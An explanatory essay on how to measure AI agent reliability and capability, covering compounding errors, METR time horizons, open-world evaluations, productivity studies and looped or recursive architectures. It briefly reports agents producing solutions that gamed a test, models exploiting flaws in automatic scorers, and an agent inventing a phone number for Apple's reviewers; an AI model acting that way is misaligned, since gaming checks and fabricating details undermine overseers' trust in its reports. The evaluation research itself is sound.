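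In *New Paper*, their post about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that if reliability kept rising in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in three years. They expect slower progress because they think going from 99 to 99.9 percent will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. The evidence supports a narrower claim than their headline: on GAIA, with one harness, newer agents are little better than older ones at repeating their successes and predicting their failures.

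### How small errors compound

A small, steady error rate could explain the collapse on Tower of Hanoi, and errors compound the same way over an agent's steps. At 99 percent accuracy per step, the chance of finishing without a mistake falls to 50 percent after about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent accuracy, that takes about 693 steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. If p is the chance of getting a step right, the longest chain that an agent completes with probability s is

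H = ln s / ln p

If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it can take only 22 steps before its chance of completing the whole task falls below 80 percent. Yann LeCun made a similar calculation in 2023, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that progress can seem to slow on short tests while it continues on long ones. Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent would barely show on a test of single steps, but the tasks it can complete at the same success rate would be ten times longer.

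The formula assumes a constant error rate and no corrections. If an agent fixes nine out of ten mistakes, a 1 percent error rate has the same effect as a 0.1 percent rate, and the chain again grows from 69 steps to 693.

Short tests give little warning of failures on long tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models and found that a model that seems reliable at 8 steps can be close to collapse at 32. For example, a model with a 97 percent success rate per step completes 78 percent of 8-step tasks but only 38 percent of 32-step tasks. The decline also varies greatly with the type of work. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on 396 tasks and found that average success fell from 76.3 percent on short tasks to 52 percent on very long ones. The drop was 46 points in the worst domain but only 3 for structured data extraction.

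### When a model sees its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary of common words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

All but the smallest models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Within each family, larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the task required no extra knowledge, and the gains from added size did not seem to be shrinking.

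A constant error rate would not explain the whole decline, because accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. When the history had no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so scale had largely solved the problem of long conversations. But when the history contained errors, even these models made more errors, and the effect grew with the share of wrong answers. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Next-token training plausibly causes it, because a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another one.

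Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the harness removed their earlier reasoning, so each turn began without it. Deleting earlier turns also helped non-reasoning models, which suggests that part of the limit comes from the set-up.

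On this task, self-conditioning was a structural limit because larger models still had it, and a change in training or set-up removed it. The finding may not apply to less artificial work, though the researchers report signs of the same effect on more realistic agent benchmarks.

Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words each model could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps, and Gemini's about one in 540. These models are from 2025, and the task is easier than most long tasks because its parts do not depend on one another.

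### How METR estimates a time horizon

Most real tasks do not divide into equal steps. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures length by the time a skilled person needs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. Software engineers attempt each of 228 tasks, typically about four times, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 percent of the tasks it has no valid measurement and uses an expert's figure instead. It then runs each AI model on the tasks repeatedly and fits a curve:

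P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the model has a 50 percent chance of success on one-hour tasks, 80 percent on 15-minute tasks and 20 percent on four-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in human time, not in how long the model can work, and METR ignores how long the AI takes.

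GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is at least a 240-fold increase, or a doubling about every five months. In its first paper, in 2025, METR found a doubling time of seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

The same proportional increase in task length does not always bring the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that difficulty hardly changes as the time a human needs goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises again. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Like Epoch AI's index, the trend does not separate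 the effect of size from that of new training methods.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that METR's curves could be explained by an agent having the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a human would need. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, with the 50 percent horizon as its half-life. The 80 percent horizon would be about 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5).

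On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes. Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. The actual success curve is much flatter, because Claude fails more often on short tasks than Ord's model predicts and succeeds more often on very long ones.

Ord has since changed his mind and now concludes that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026). But a flat success curve does not show this either. For example, half of all tasks at every length might suit the agent and have a half-life of 1,000 minutes, while the other half do not and have a half-life of 10 minutes. The risk within each task is constant, but the average curve has a 50 percent horizon of 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 7 minutes, not the 16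 minutes that a single constant rate would give. Long tasks seem less risky per minute because almost all the successes on them come from tasks that suit the agent.

Zhao shows that repeated runs can help distinguish between the two explanations. If the risk is constant within each task, two successful runs of a 30-minute task are as likely as one successful run of a 60-minute task, because both involve 60 minutes of exposure. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. If risk falls during a task, the two short runs are less likely to both succeed than the long run is to succeed, because they go through the riskier early part twice. If risk rises during a task, the two short runs are more likely to both succeed.

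In METR's original data, two short runs did better than constant risk would imply for all five leading models that Zhao examined, which counts against falling risk. In the newer data, this held for nine of ten leading models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues, and nobody has checked this by running the same task at several lengths. Difficulty for an AI may grow faster than the time a human needs. Ord's original model does not fit Opus 4.5's results, but how risk changes within a task is still unknown.

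The question matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. For Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate implies a 99 percent horizon of about 4 minutes. A curve of the form METR uses, drawn through the two measured points, puts it at about 7 seconds. Both figures are extrapolations, so a buyer who needs 99 percent reliability should test for it directly.

### Why the newest horizons are unstable

When METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with the current one, its estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes, though the model had not changed. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20 percent.

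The best models solve most of METR's tasks, so their time horizons depend on the few longest ones. On a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's, raising success on tasks of a given length from 40 to 50 percent doubles the horizon. If there were only ten tasks of that length, one more success would double it. METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian report that its chart ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos. The chart therefore doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

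Cheating adds to the uncertainty, because a model may pass an automatic scorer by exploiting a flaw in it. If the tester counts that run as a success, the horizon partly measures skill at finding flaws. Counting it as a failure can understate the ability of a model that could also have done the task without the exploit. With so few long tasks, either choice can change the estimate substantially.

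### Whether errors become more random

Agents A and B also differ in how much of their error is random. If a success counts as an error of 0 and a failure as 1, both agents have an average squared error of 0.2. Statisticians split this into bias, the part that is the same in every run, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. For A, bias accounts for 0.2² = 0.04 and variance for 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so 80 percent of its error is random, while none of B's is.

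*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses "incoherence" for the random share of a model's error. It found that failures became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or acted. The effect of size depended on the experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. A larger model can be both more incoherent and more accurate than a smaller one if it makes far fewer systematic mistakes but about as many random ones.

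Zhao reports an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, in which repeated runs by the same model on the same task all had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 percent. In this respect, the agents were more like B than their average scores alone would suggest.

Random errors are easier to reduce after training than consistent ones. If model A has an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly, taking the majority of nine answers raises its accuracy to 98 percent. Model B, which always fails the same 20 percent of questions, gains nothing. Voting works only if wrong answers are independent enough to be outvoted. Sinha and colleagues found that it brought only marginal improvement on a task that requires keeping a running total.

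### How many runs a claim of reliability needs

An agent with a true success rate of 55 percent would succeed in five out of five runs about one time in twenty, so five successes are weak evidence of reliability. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99 percent of the time, a tester needs about 300 independent runs without a failure, or about 3,000 for 99.9 percent. Running τ-bench's 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs, fewer than either threshold requires.

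The reliability required of an agent should depend on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90 percent success rate may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output, but unacceptable if that output takes effect at once. For unattended, high-stakes work, they think accuracy would have to reach between 99.9 and 99.999 percent before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. Few benchmarks are large enough to test that, so the evidence will probably have to come from long periods of supervised use.

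## Measure performance on real work

An agent can succeed consistently on a benchmark and still be little use at work, where nobody has defined exactly what counts as a right answer. It can also fail a benchmark because of an obstacle that a colleague would quickly remove. Researchers have therefore begun to test agents on real tasks, such as publishing an app or writing a research paper, and to measure what happens when people use AI in their own work.

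### Why machine grading misleads in both directions

Automatically graded benchmarks and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards both need precisely specified tasks whose results a program can check. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that developers can therefore train on whatever a benchmark can measure. Some platforms, such as Harbor, support both testing and training. Ordinary work is messier than benchmark tasks. A customer may change her mind halfway through, or a form may require a document that nobody mentioned.

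Benchmarks can also underrate an agent. At $1,000 per task, a single run of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would cost $500,000, so testers set much lower limits on tokens and time. With hundreds of tasks, they also can't help every agent past trivial obstacles. Scores on web benchmarks have depended partly on how often a site showed the agent a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps programs out. An agent that failed the CAPTCHA might have completed the task itself easily.

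An average over many cheap runs also doesn't show what an agent can do with a generous budget and a little help. This matters for early warning, because an ability that is expensive to use today may soon become cheap.

### Open-world evaluation

In an open-world evaluation, agents attempt a few long tasks in real settings, and researchers closely study what the agents did. Kapoor and colleagues list five typical features. The agent works in the real world instead of a closed test environment. The task would take a person days or weeks. There are only a few tasks, perhaps one. People may step in when the agent gets stuck. The conclusions come mainly from the logs, not from an average score. An evaluation doesn't need all five features. For example, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) for about $20,000,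 and this counts as an open-world evaluation even though the agents worked in a closed environment.

One success refutes the claim that agents cannot do a task, but it is very weak evidence of how often they would succeed. Single runs are also not enough to rank models, because two runs of the same model may differ more than runs of two different models.

Human help makes it easier to find the upper limit of what an AI agent can do, but harder to tell how much of the ability is the agent's own. In March 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to train a transformer to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and produced solutions that gamed the test. Claude Code succeeded only with guidance from a person who could tell a real solution from a fake one. Its transformer could then carry out multi-step computations that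 were not in its training data.

Much of the recommended practice makes up for the small samples. Testers should rehearse to find faults in the set-up, record every intervention and the reason for it, watch the agent while it works, report the cost and publish the logs. A long task can produce hundreds of millions of tokens, so testers will probably miss things that outsiders could find in the logs.

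They should also say exactly what they are measuring. When Cursor, which makes coding tools, had hundreds of agents build a web browser in a week, people disagreed sharply about the result, as they did about Carlini's compiler. Users of the compiler complained of basic faults, such as that it could not compile the simplest example program without extra set-up. Both projects were good evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined job, but not that they can deliver software ready for users.

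### An app in Apple's store

Kapoor and colleagues run CRUX, a project that regularly conducts open-world evaluations. In its first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The code was easy to write, but the agent also had to sign the app digitally, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit the app to reviewers it did not control. The team used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and gave it a virtual Mac and an email account. The setup took about eight hours of human work and $50.

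The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, but development and submission cost only $25. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, which the harness prompted the agent to do every five minutes. At first these checks cost $35 an hour, which would have come to $8,400 over ten days. Partway through, the agent switched, without being told to, to a cheaper way of checking that cost $3 an hour.

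People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or faults in the set-up. For example, Apple deliberately stops software from approving certain security requests. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it could not find login details that the team had already given it. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one, and the team noticed this only later. The finished app works, except for a sound switch that does nothing.

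Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment did not test whether the agent could respond to a rejection. A simple breathing app is also weak evidence of how the agent would handle harder software. But a broken switch would not deter someone who wants to flood the store with apps, and $25 per app is a low price. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing the result.

### Six days on an unpublished research question

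A later CRUX experiment set a much harder task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up or remember the answers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data has drifted from the data a model learned from. The papers' own authors graded the results as they would for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

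Some companies have instead submitted AI-written papers for blind review at conferences. An acceptance is weak evidence. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Companies can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that were accepted.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing credit. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewing tools. The authors scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, which are both clear rejections.

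The agents could handle the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing servers by themselves, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. Their first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own, but they dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Their internal reviewer never recommended acceptance, and they responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

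In pilot runs with reasoning switched off, the same model wrote worse papers and read less of the literature, but it failed in the same ways. The extra computation used for reasoning therefore improved the papers without removing the main failures. A structural limit would produce this pattern, but two settings of one model are far too few to show that such a limit exists. The study also did not compare models of different sizes.

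A faulty harness could explain the failures, since a bug forced OpenClaw to restart 19 times across the two main runs, and the agent lost context each time. To check, the researchers gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. It used real data better but otherwise failed in much the same way, and it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. The harness is therefore a less likely cause, though the researchers had put less work into tuning Codex.

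The authors knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They disclose this and have published the reviews and most of the underlying material. The agents had no option to report failure, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Both papers seem bad enough that a more sympathetic reviewer would also have rejected them. But two questions cannot show how agents would do on less original research, and stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, have come out since.

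### Trials with and without AI

The agents in the CRUX experiments worked mostly alone. At work, a person usually works with the AI system and spends time explaining the task, waiting, and checking and fixing the result. Benchmarks leave out this time. Researchers can include it by running a randomised trial, in which they randomly allow or forbid AI on each of a developer's tasks and compare how long the tasks take.

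An agent can save time on one job and lose time on another at the same success rate, depending on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a job takes a developer 60 minutes by hand, and an agent gets such jobs right 80 percent of the time. She needs 5 minutes to explain the job and 20 to check the result, and if the agent has failed, she does the job herself. The average time with AI is 5 + 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 37 minutes. But if the code belongs to a large project and checking takes 45 minutes, the average at the same success rate is 62 minutes, which is slower than working by hand.

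METR ran such a trial in 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who unexpectedly took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues) cites this as evidence that ability in the lab may not carry over to use in context. The result applies to those developers and the tools of that time. In other controlled experiments, AI made developers 21 to 56 percent faster, but on isolated tasks, according to the literature review in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026).

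METR has since found its method less reliable and has considered using surveys and observational data instead. A trial like this works only if developers are willing to do some of their tasks without AI, and fewer will be willing as the tools improve. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves her 25 percent of her time. But if she keeps the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, because she doesn't want to risk doing them by hand, the trial will find no saving. This selection makes AI look less useful than it is, and the error grows as AI improves.

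Trials also need many tasks, because task times vary so much. If the standard deviation of task times is a factor of 2.7, researchers need about 250 tasks with AI and 250 without to reduce the 95 percent margin of error to the size of a 19 percent slowdown. They need fewer if developers estimate the length of each task in advance and the analysis adjusts for those estimates.

### Whether people would accept the work

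Code that passes SWE-bench's tests may still not satisfy a project's maintainers, who also want code that others can read and change later. Kapoor and colleagues report that maintainers would reject many, and perhaps most, of the passing solutions. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found that some tests reject correct fixes. The first problem inflates scores and the second lowers them, so there is no simple way to correct the scores.

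A rejection does not always reveal a limit of the model. The agent may not have been told about the project's conventions, and maintainers also reject plenty of code written by people. A fair study would have maintainers judge human and AI code together without knowing which is which.

In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of long professional tasks, experts judge the quality of the work. Many published results come from a variant called GDPval-AA, in which a language model does the grading. This is much cheaper, but a model may be more likely than an expert to give a high grade to a polished document with a serious mistake in it. The Remote Labor Index uses complete freelance projects and judges the results by whether a client would accept them.

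An agent can seem much more capable when its work is judged in separate pieces than when it is judged on whole projects. Suppose a project has ten parts, and the agent's work on each is good enough 80 percent of the time. An expert who grades the parts one by one will approve most of them. If the failures are independent, a client who needs all ten will get an acceptable project only 11 percent of the time.

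### A company that set out to double its output

Company records can show how AI changes output over months or years, and for far more people than a trial can include. A study by He and colleagues uses data from a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity within a year. The executive chose to measure productivity by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before merging it. The company did not limit the use of AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

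The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026.

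The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Averaged over all months of use, the study's preferred method gave an increase of 22 percent. Two other methods, which compare new users only with developers who had not yet started, gave 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

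Developers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to raise their pull request counts, although the metric rewards doing so. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and most of the gain in the count appeared gradually as developers used AI more, not when the target was announced. These figures do not measure what the extra code was worth to customers.

The researchers also could not tell whether better models had caused the increase. Three Claude models came out during the period, and the researchers looked for a jump in output after each. They then tested a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model came out, and found an equally large effect. Output and AI use were both climbing steeply, so almost any date would have looked like the start of an improvement. Records like these are therefore weak evidence of how much scaling contributed.

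### Where the extra work went

Human review did not keep up with the extra code. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Because the total had also grown, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Human reviews also became less detailed, and the share of pull requests with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent.

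The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence against slower damage, such as code that works now but will be hard to change in two years.

Review is a burden elsewhere too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites a study that found many AI-written pull requests received no review.

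Faster coding may therefore lead to few extra products even if the model is very good at writing code. Suppose coding takes 30 percent of the time between an idea and a release. If AI makes coding three times as fast, the total time falls by only 20 percent, and even instant coding would cut it by 30. The other 70 percent goes on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and waiting for approval. He and colleagues draw a parallel with the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only where companies also reorganised work, taught new skills and let more people make decisions.

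A company can find out whether its organisation or its model limits output by changing one and keeping the other the same. If it releases more products after adding reviewers, review was a bottleneck. If a better model writes code that needs less checking, the old model was partly responsible for the limit.

Without such a comparison, the cause can be hard to identify. At the company in the study, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. The models may perform poorly on old code, or changes to old code may need more caution and approvals. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, which might suit the models better.

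### Choosing a method

| Method | What it can establish | Cost | Sample size | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-graded benchmark | Average success on precisely specified tasks | Low per task, but tens of thousands of dollars for some agents | Dozens to hundreds of tasks | Training on similar tasks raises scores; trivial obstacles and low budgets reduce them |
| Open-world evaluation | That an agent can do a job at least once, and where it gets stuck | About $1,000 for the app and $20,000 for the compiler, plus staff time | One or a few runs | Chance, and unclear credit when people help |
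| Shadow evaluation | Whether an agent can make progress on a new, open-ended question | $3,000 per run for the model, plus computing and days of expert time | Two questions so far | Graders who know the author is an AI and have their own answer |
| Randomised trial | How much AI changes the time people need | Hundreds of hours of skilled work | Hundreds of tasks | Developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most |
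| Judgement by maintainers, experts or clients | Whether the work is good enough to use | Expert time for every item | Dozens to hundreds of items | Standards differ between judges, and often no human work is judged alongside |
| Field study | How output and workload change across an organisation | Little computing, but access to private records | Hundreds of developers over years | People choose when to use AI, and other things change at the same time |

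## Change how the system computes: recurrence, search, tools and world models

If a failure persists after the earlier checks, the cause may be how the system computes. Developers can then let the model run its layers more times, search through candidate answers with a checker, or hand exact work to ordinary software. They can also train the model on a different kind of prediction. Each change targets a different limit, and only some have worked at large scale.

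### Transformers that loop

A chain of thought gives a transformer extra steps, but the model has to put its intermediate results into words. A looped transformer instead runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. This is called latent reasoning, because the intermediate results stay inside the network as numbers.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, describe the usual design of a recurrent model. The first layers process the text, a middle block runs several times, and the last layers make the prediction. Before each pass through the block, the model mixes the output of the first layers back in, so later passes keep the original input. With two layers at each end and a four-layer block that runs four times, the model computes 20 layers but stores only eight layers of weights.

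*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) trained two such models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) gave the larger one, with 2.6 billion parameters, further reinforcement learning. The resulting model scored 26.7 percent on the 2026 AIME competition, equivalent to 8 of 30 problems, while the non-looped Qwen3-4B scored 3.3 percent, or one problem. But Ouro makes four passes per token and was trained differently from Qwen3-4B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping.

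Running a layer again takes as much compute as adding a new one, so a fairer comparison keeps compute equal. Schwethelm and colleagues made this comparison in 116 training runs with one, two, four or eight passes. They found that a block that runs r times is worth about r^0.46 different blocks, or 1.9 blocks for four passes. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes matched an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. By this measure, looping uses compute less efficiently than adding different blocks, and the disadvantage persisted in a test with about 20 times the compute of their largest regular run.

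After almost 600 runs, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found in *Truncate or Not?* that ordinary models make the best use of compute. In their formula, two passes are worth 1.9 blocks, four are worth 2.5, and no number of passes is worth more than about 3. The two studies nearly agree on eight passes, but Schwethelm's formula gives only 1.4 blocks for two, perhaps because it is a power law, which cannot rise quickly and then level off. In a direct test, a model with two passes slightly beat an ordinary one while using 27 percent fewer parameters and 8 percent more training compute. That would be a good trade on a device with little memory.

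These comparisons put looping at a disadvantage, because at equal compute the looped model has fewer parameters to store knowledge. *SMELT* (2026) avoids this with mixture-of-experts models, whose layers each contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Adding experts adds parameters but hardly any compute. In one design, the middle six of 12 layers run twice. The researchers made the layers narrower to offset the compute of the extra pass, then raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288 to restore the parameter count. They also matched the memory used for earlier tokens. With compute per token, parameter count and memory all nearly equal, the looped models needed 6.8 to 18 percent less training compute to reach the same loss, at sizes up to 54 billion parameters.

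*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, Meta, 2026) reports a larger gain on reasoning benchmarks. A looped model with 1.3 billion parameters matched an ordinary one with 2.9 billion at equal training compute, though it needed more compute to answer. Looping may improve reasoning more than it improves loss. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier work in which looped models did worse on loss and factual knowledge at equal compute but matched or beat ordinary models on reasoning tests. This makes sense if facts need storage and reasoning needs sequential steps.

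So looping can be a real improvement, but the evidence comes from fairly small models. Training the larger Ouro model took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token for each of four passes. That is less than a fortieth of the training compute of the stronger models in the Korean reasoning study.

### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which are not language models, take recurrence much further. Each takes a puzzle as a grid and outputs a whole solution grid, which it improves over several rounds.

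HRM has 27 million parameters in two networks, one that updates quickly and one that updates slowly, a design inspired by the brain. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced TRM, which has a single two-layer network with as few as 5 to 7 million parameters. The network works with the puzzle, its current answer and a set of numerical working notes. It updates the notes six times, then updates the answer once. It does this three times per round for up to 16 rounds, for a total of up to 672 layers of computation in sequence. In training, the network learns from its errors after every round.

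On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus with only 1,000 training puzzles, TRM solved 87.4 percent of the test puzzles and HRM solved 55 percent. Neither DeepSeek-R1 nor a 27-million-parameter network that predicted the solution in one go solved any. This is good evidence that repeated computation can overcome a limit on depth. On the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, TRM scored 44.6 percent and HRM 40.3, compared with 37 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger language model.

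The ARC comparison is less fair than it seems. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* explains that HRM trains on example pairs from the tasks it is tested on, whereas a language model sees the examples only in its prompt. This isn't cheating, because the test answers are not in HRM's training data. When ARC Prize trained HRM on the evaluation tasks alone, without the other 560 tasks, its score fell only from 41 percent to 31 percent. Most of its performance therefore came from training on the evaluation tasks. On hidden tasks, with the same kind of training, HRM scored 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

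HRM also isn't given a task's examples when it answers. It receives only the test grid and an identification code, so it has to learn during training which rule belongs to which code. TRM works the same way. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) swapped the codes on a published TRM, and its score fell from 40 percent to zero. Such a network can't attempt a new puzzle until someone trains it on that puzzle's examples.

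ARC Prize also tested which part of HRM produced its scores. An ordinary transformer of the same size, put through the same procedure, came within about 5 points, so the two-speed design mattered little. The rounds of refinement mattered much more. Going from one round to two added 13 points, and eight rounds doubled the score. But much of this benefit came from training. When limited to one round, a model trained with up to 16 scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. In the TRM that Roye-Azar and colleagues tested, the first recursion step gave 38.25 percent, and later steps raised this only to 40.5. Voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle contributed more, since the model scored 29.25 percent without it.

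On ARC, then, looping mainly helps these networks learn. Sudoku seems to need the depth itself, as Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiments suggest:

| Version of TRM | Sudoku-Extreme accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 87.4% |
| Four layers and half as many updates of the notes | 79.5% |
| Attention instead of a simpler way to combine cells | 74.7% |
| 12 layers of computation per round instead of 42 | 73.7% |
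| One internal state instead of separate notes and answer | 71.9% |
| Learning only from the last two updates in each round (one of the notes, one of the answer) | 56.5% |

Even TRM's separate answer is unnecessary. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) use a single state in which some numbers change quickly and others slowly, and they read the answer only from the slow ones. Their model beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku-Extreme with the same data, parameters and compute. They argue that the separate answer helped TRM because it changed slowly, which discouraged memorization. A plain single-state network solved more than 99 percent of its training puzzles but less than 60 percent of new ones.

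Nobody has shown that these networks improve with size. TRM got worse with more layers, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes to too little training data. The best design also depends on the puzzle. The version that did best on Sudoku solved none of the hard mazes, while the version with attention solved 85 percent. These results are a reason to try recurrence in larger systems, but they do not show that a tiny network can replace a language model.

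### Search with a checker

A model may be able to produce the right answer but rarely do so. Search addresses this by having the system propose an answer, test it, and use the result to revise it until it passes. Chollet and colleagues call this a refinement loop and consider it the central theme of ARC research in 2025.

On an ARC task, for example, a language model can write a short program to turn each example input into its output. The harness runs the program on the examples and reports which grids came out wrong, and the model tries again. One entrant's system wrote its solutions in Python and saved useful pieces in a library, while another's wrote them in plain language. A refinement loop can change a network's parameters instead of a program. CompressARC starts a new network of 76,000 parameters for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It solved 20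 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks with no earlier training.

The loop depends on a checker that is cheap and almost never wrong. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1 percent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it will accept about one right answer and ten wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only a 9 percent chance of being right. Searching for longer does not improve those odds. If the checker accepts only one wrong answer in 100,000, the chance rises to 99 percent. Harder problems need a better checker because right answers are rarer among the candidates. Finding a right answer also takes more checks, so the cost of each one matters. At a tenth of a cent each, 1,000 checks cost a dollar, but they cost $100,000 if an expert charges $100 for each one.

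Checking a program against ARC's examples takes little compute, but the check is imperfect. If the rule is to colour the largest shape, and that shape is also the leftmost in all three examples, a program that colours the leftmost shape will pass every check and may still fail the test.

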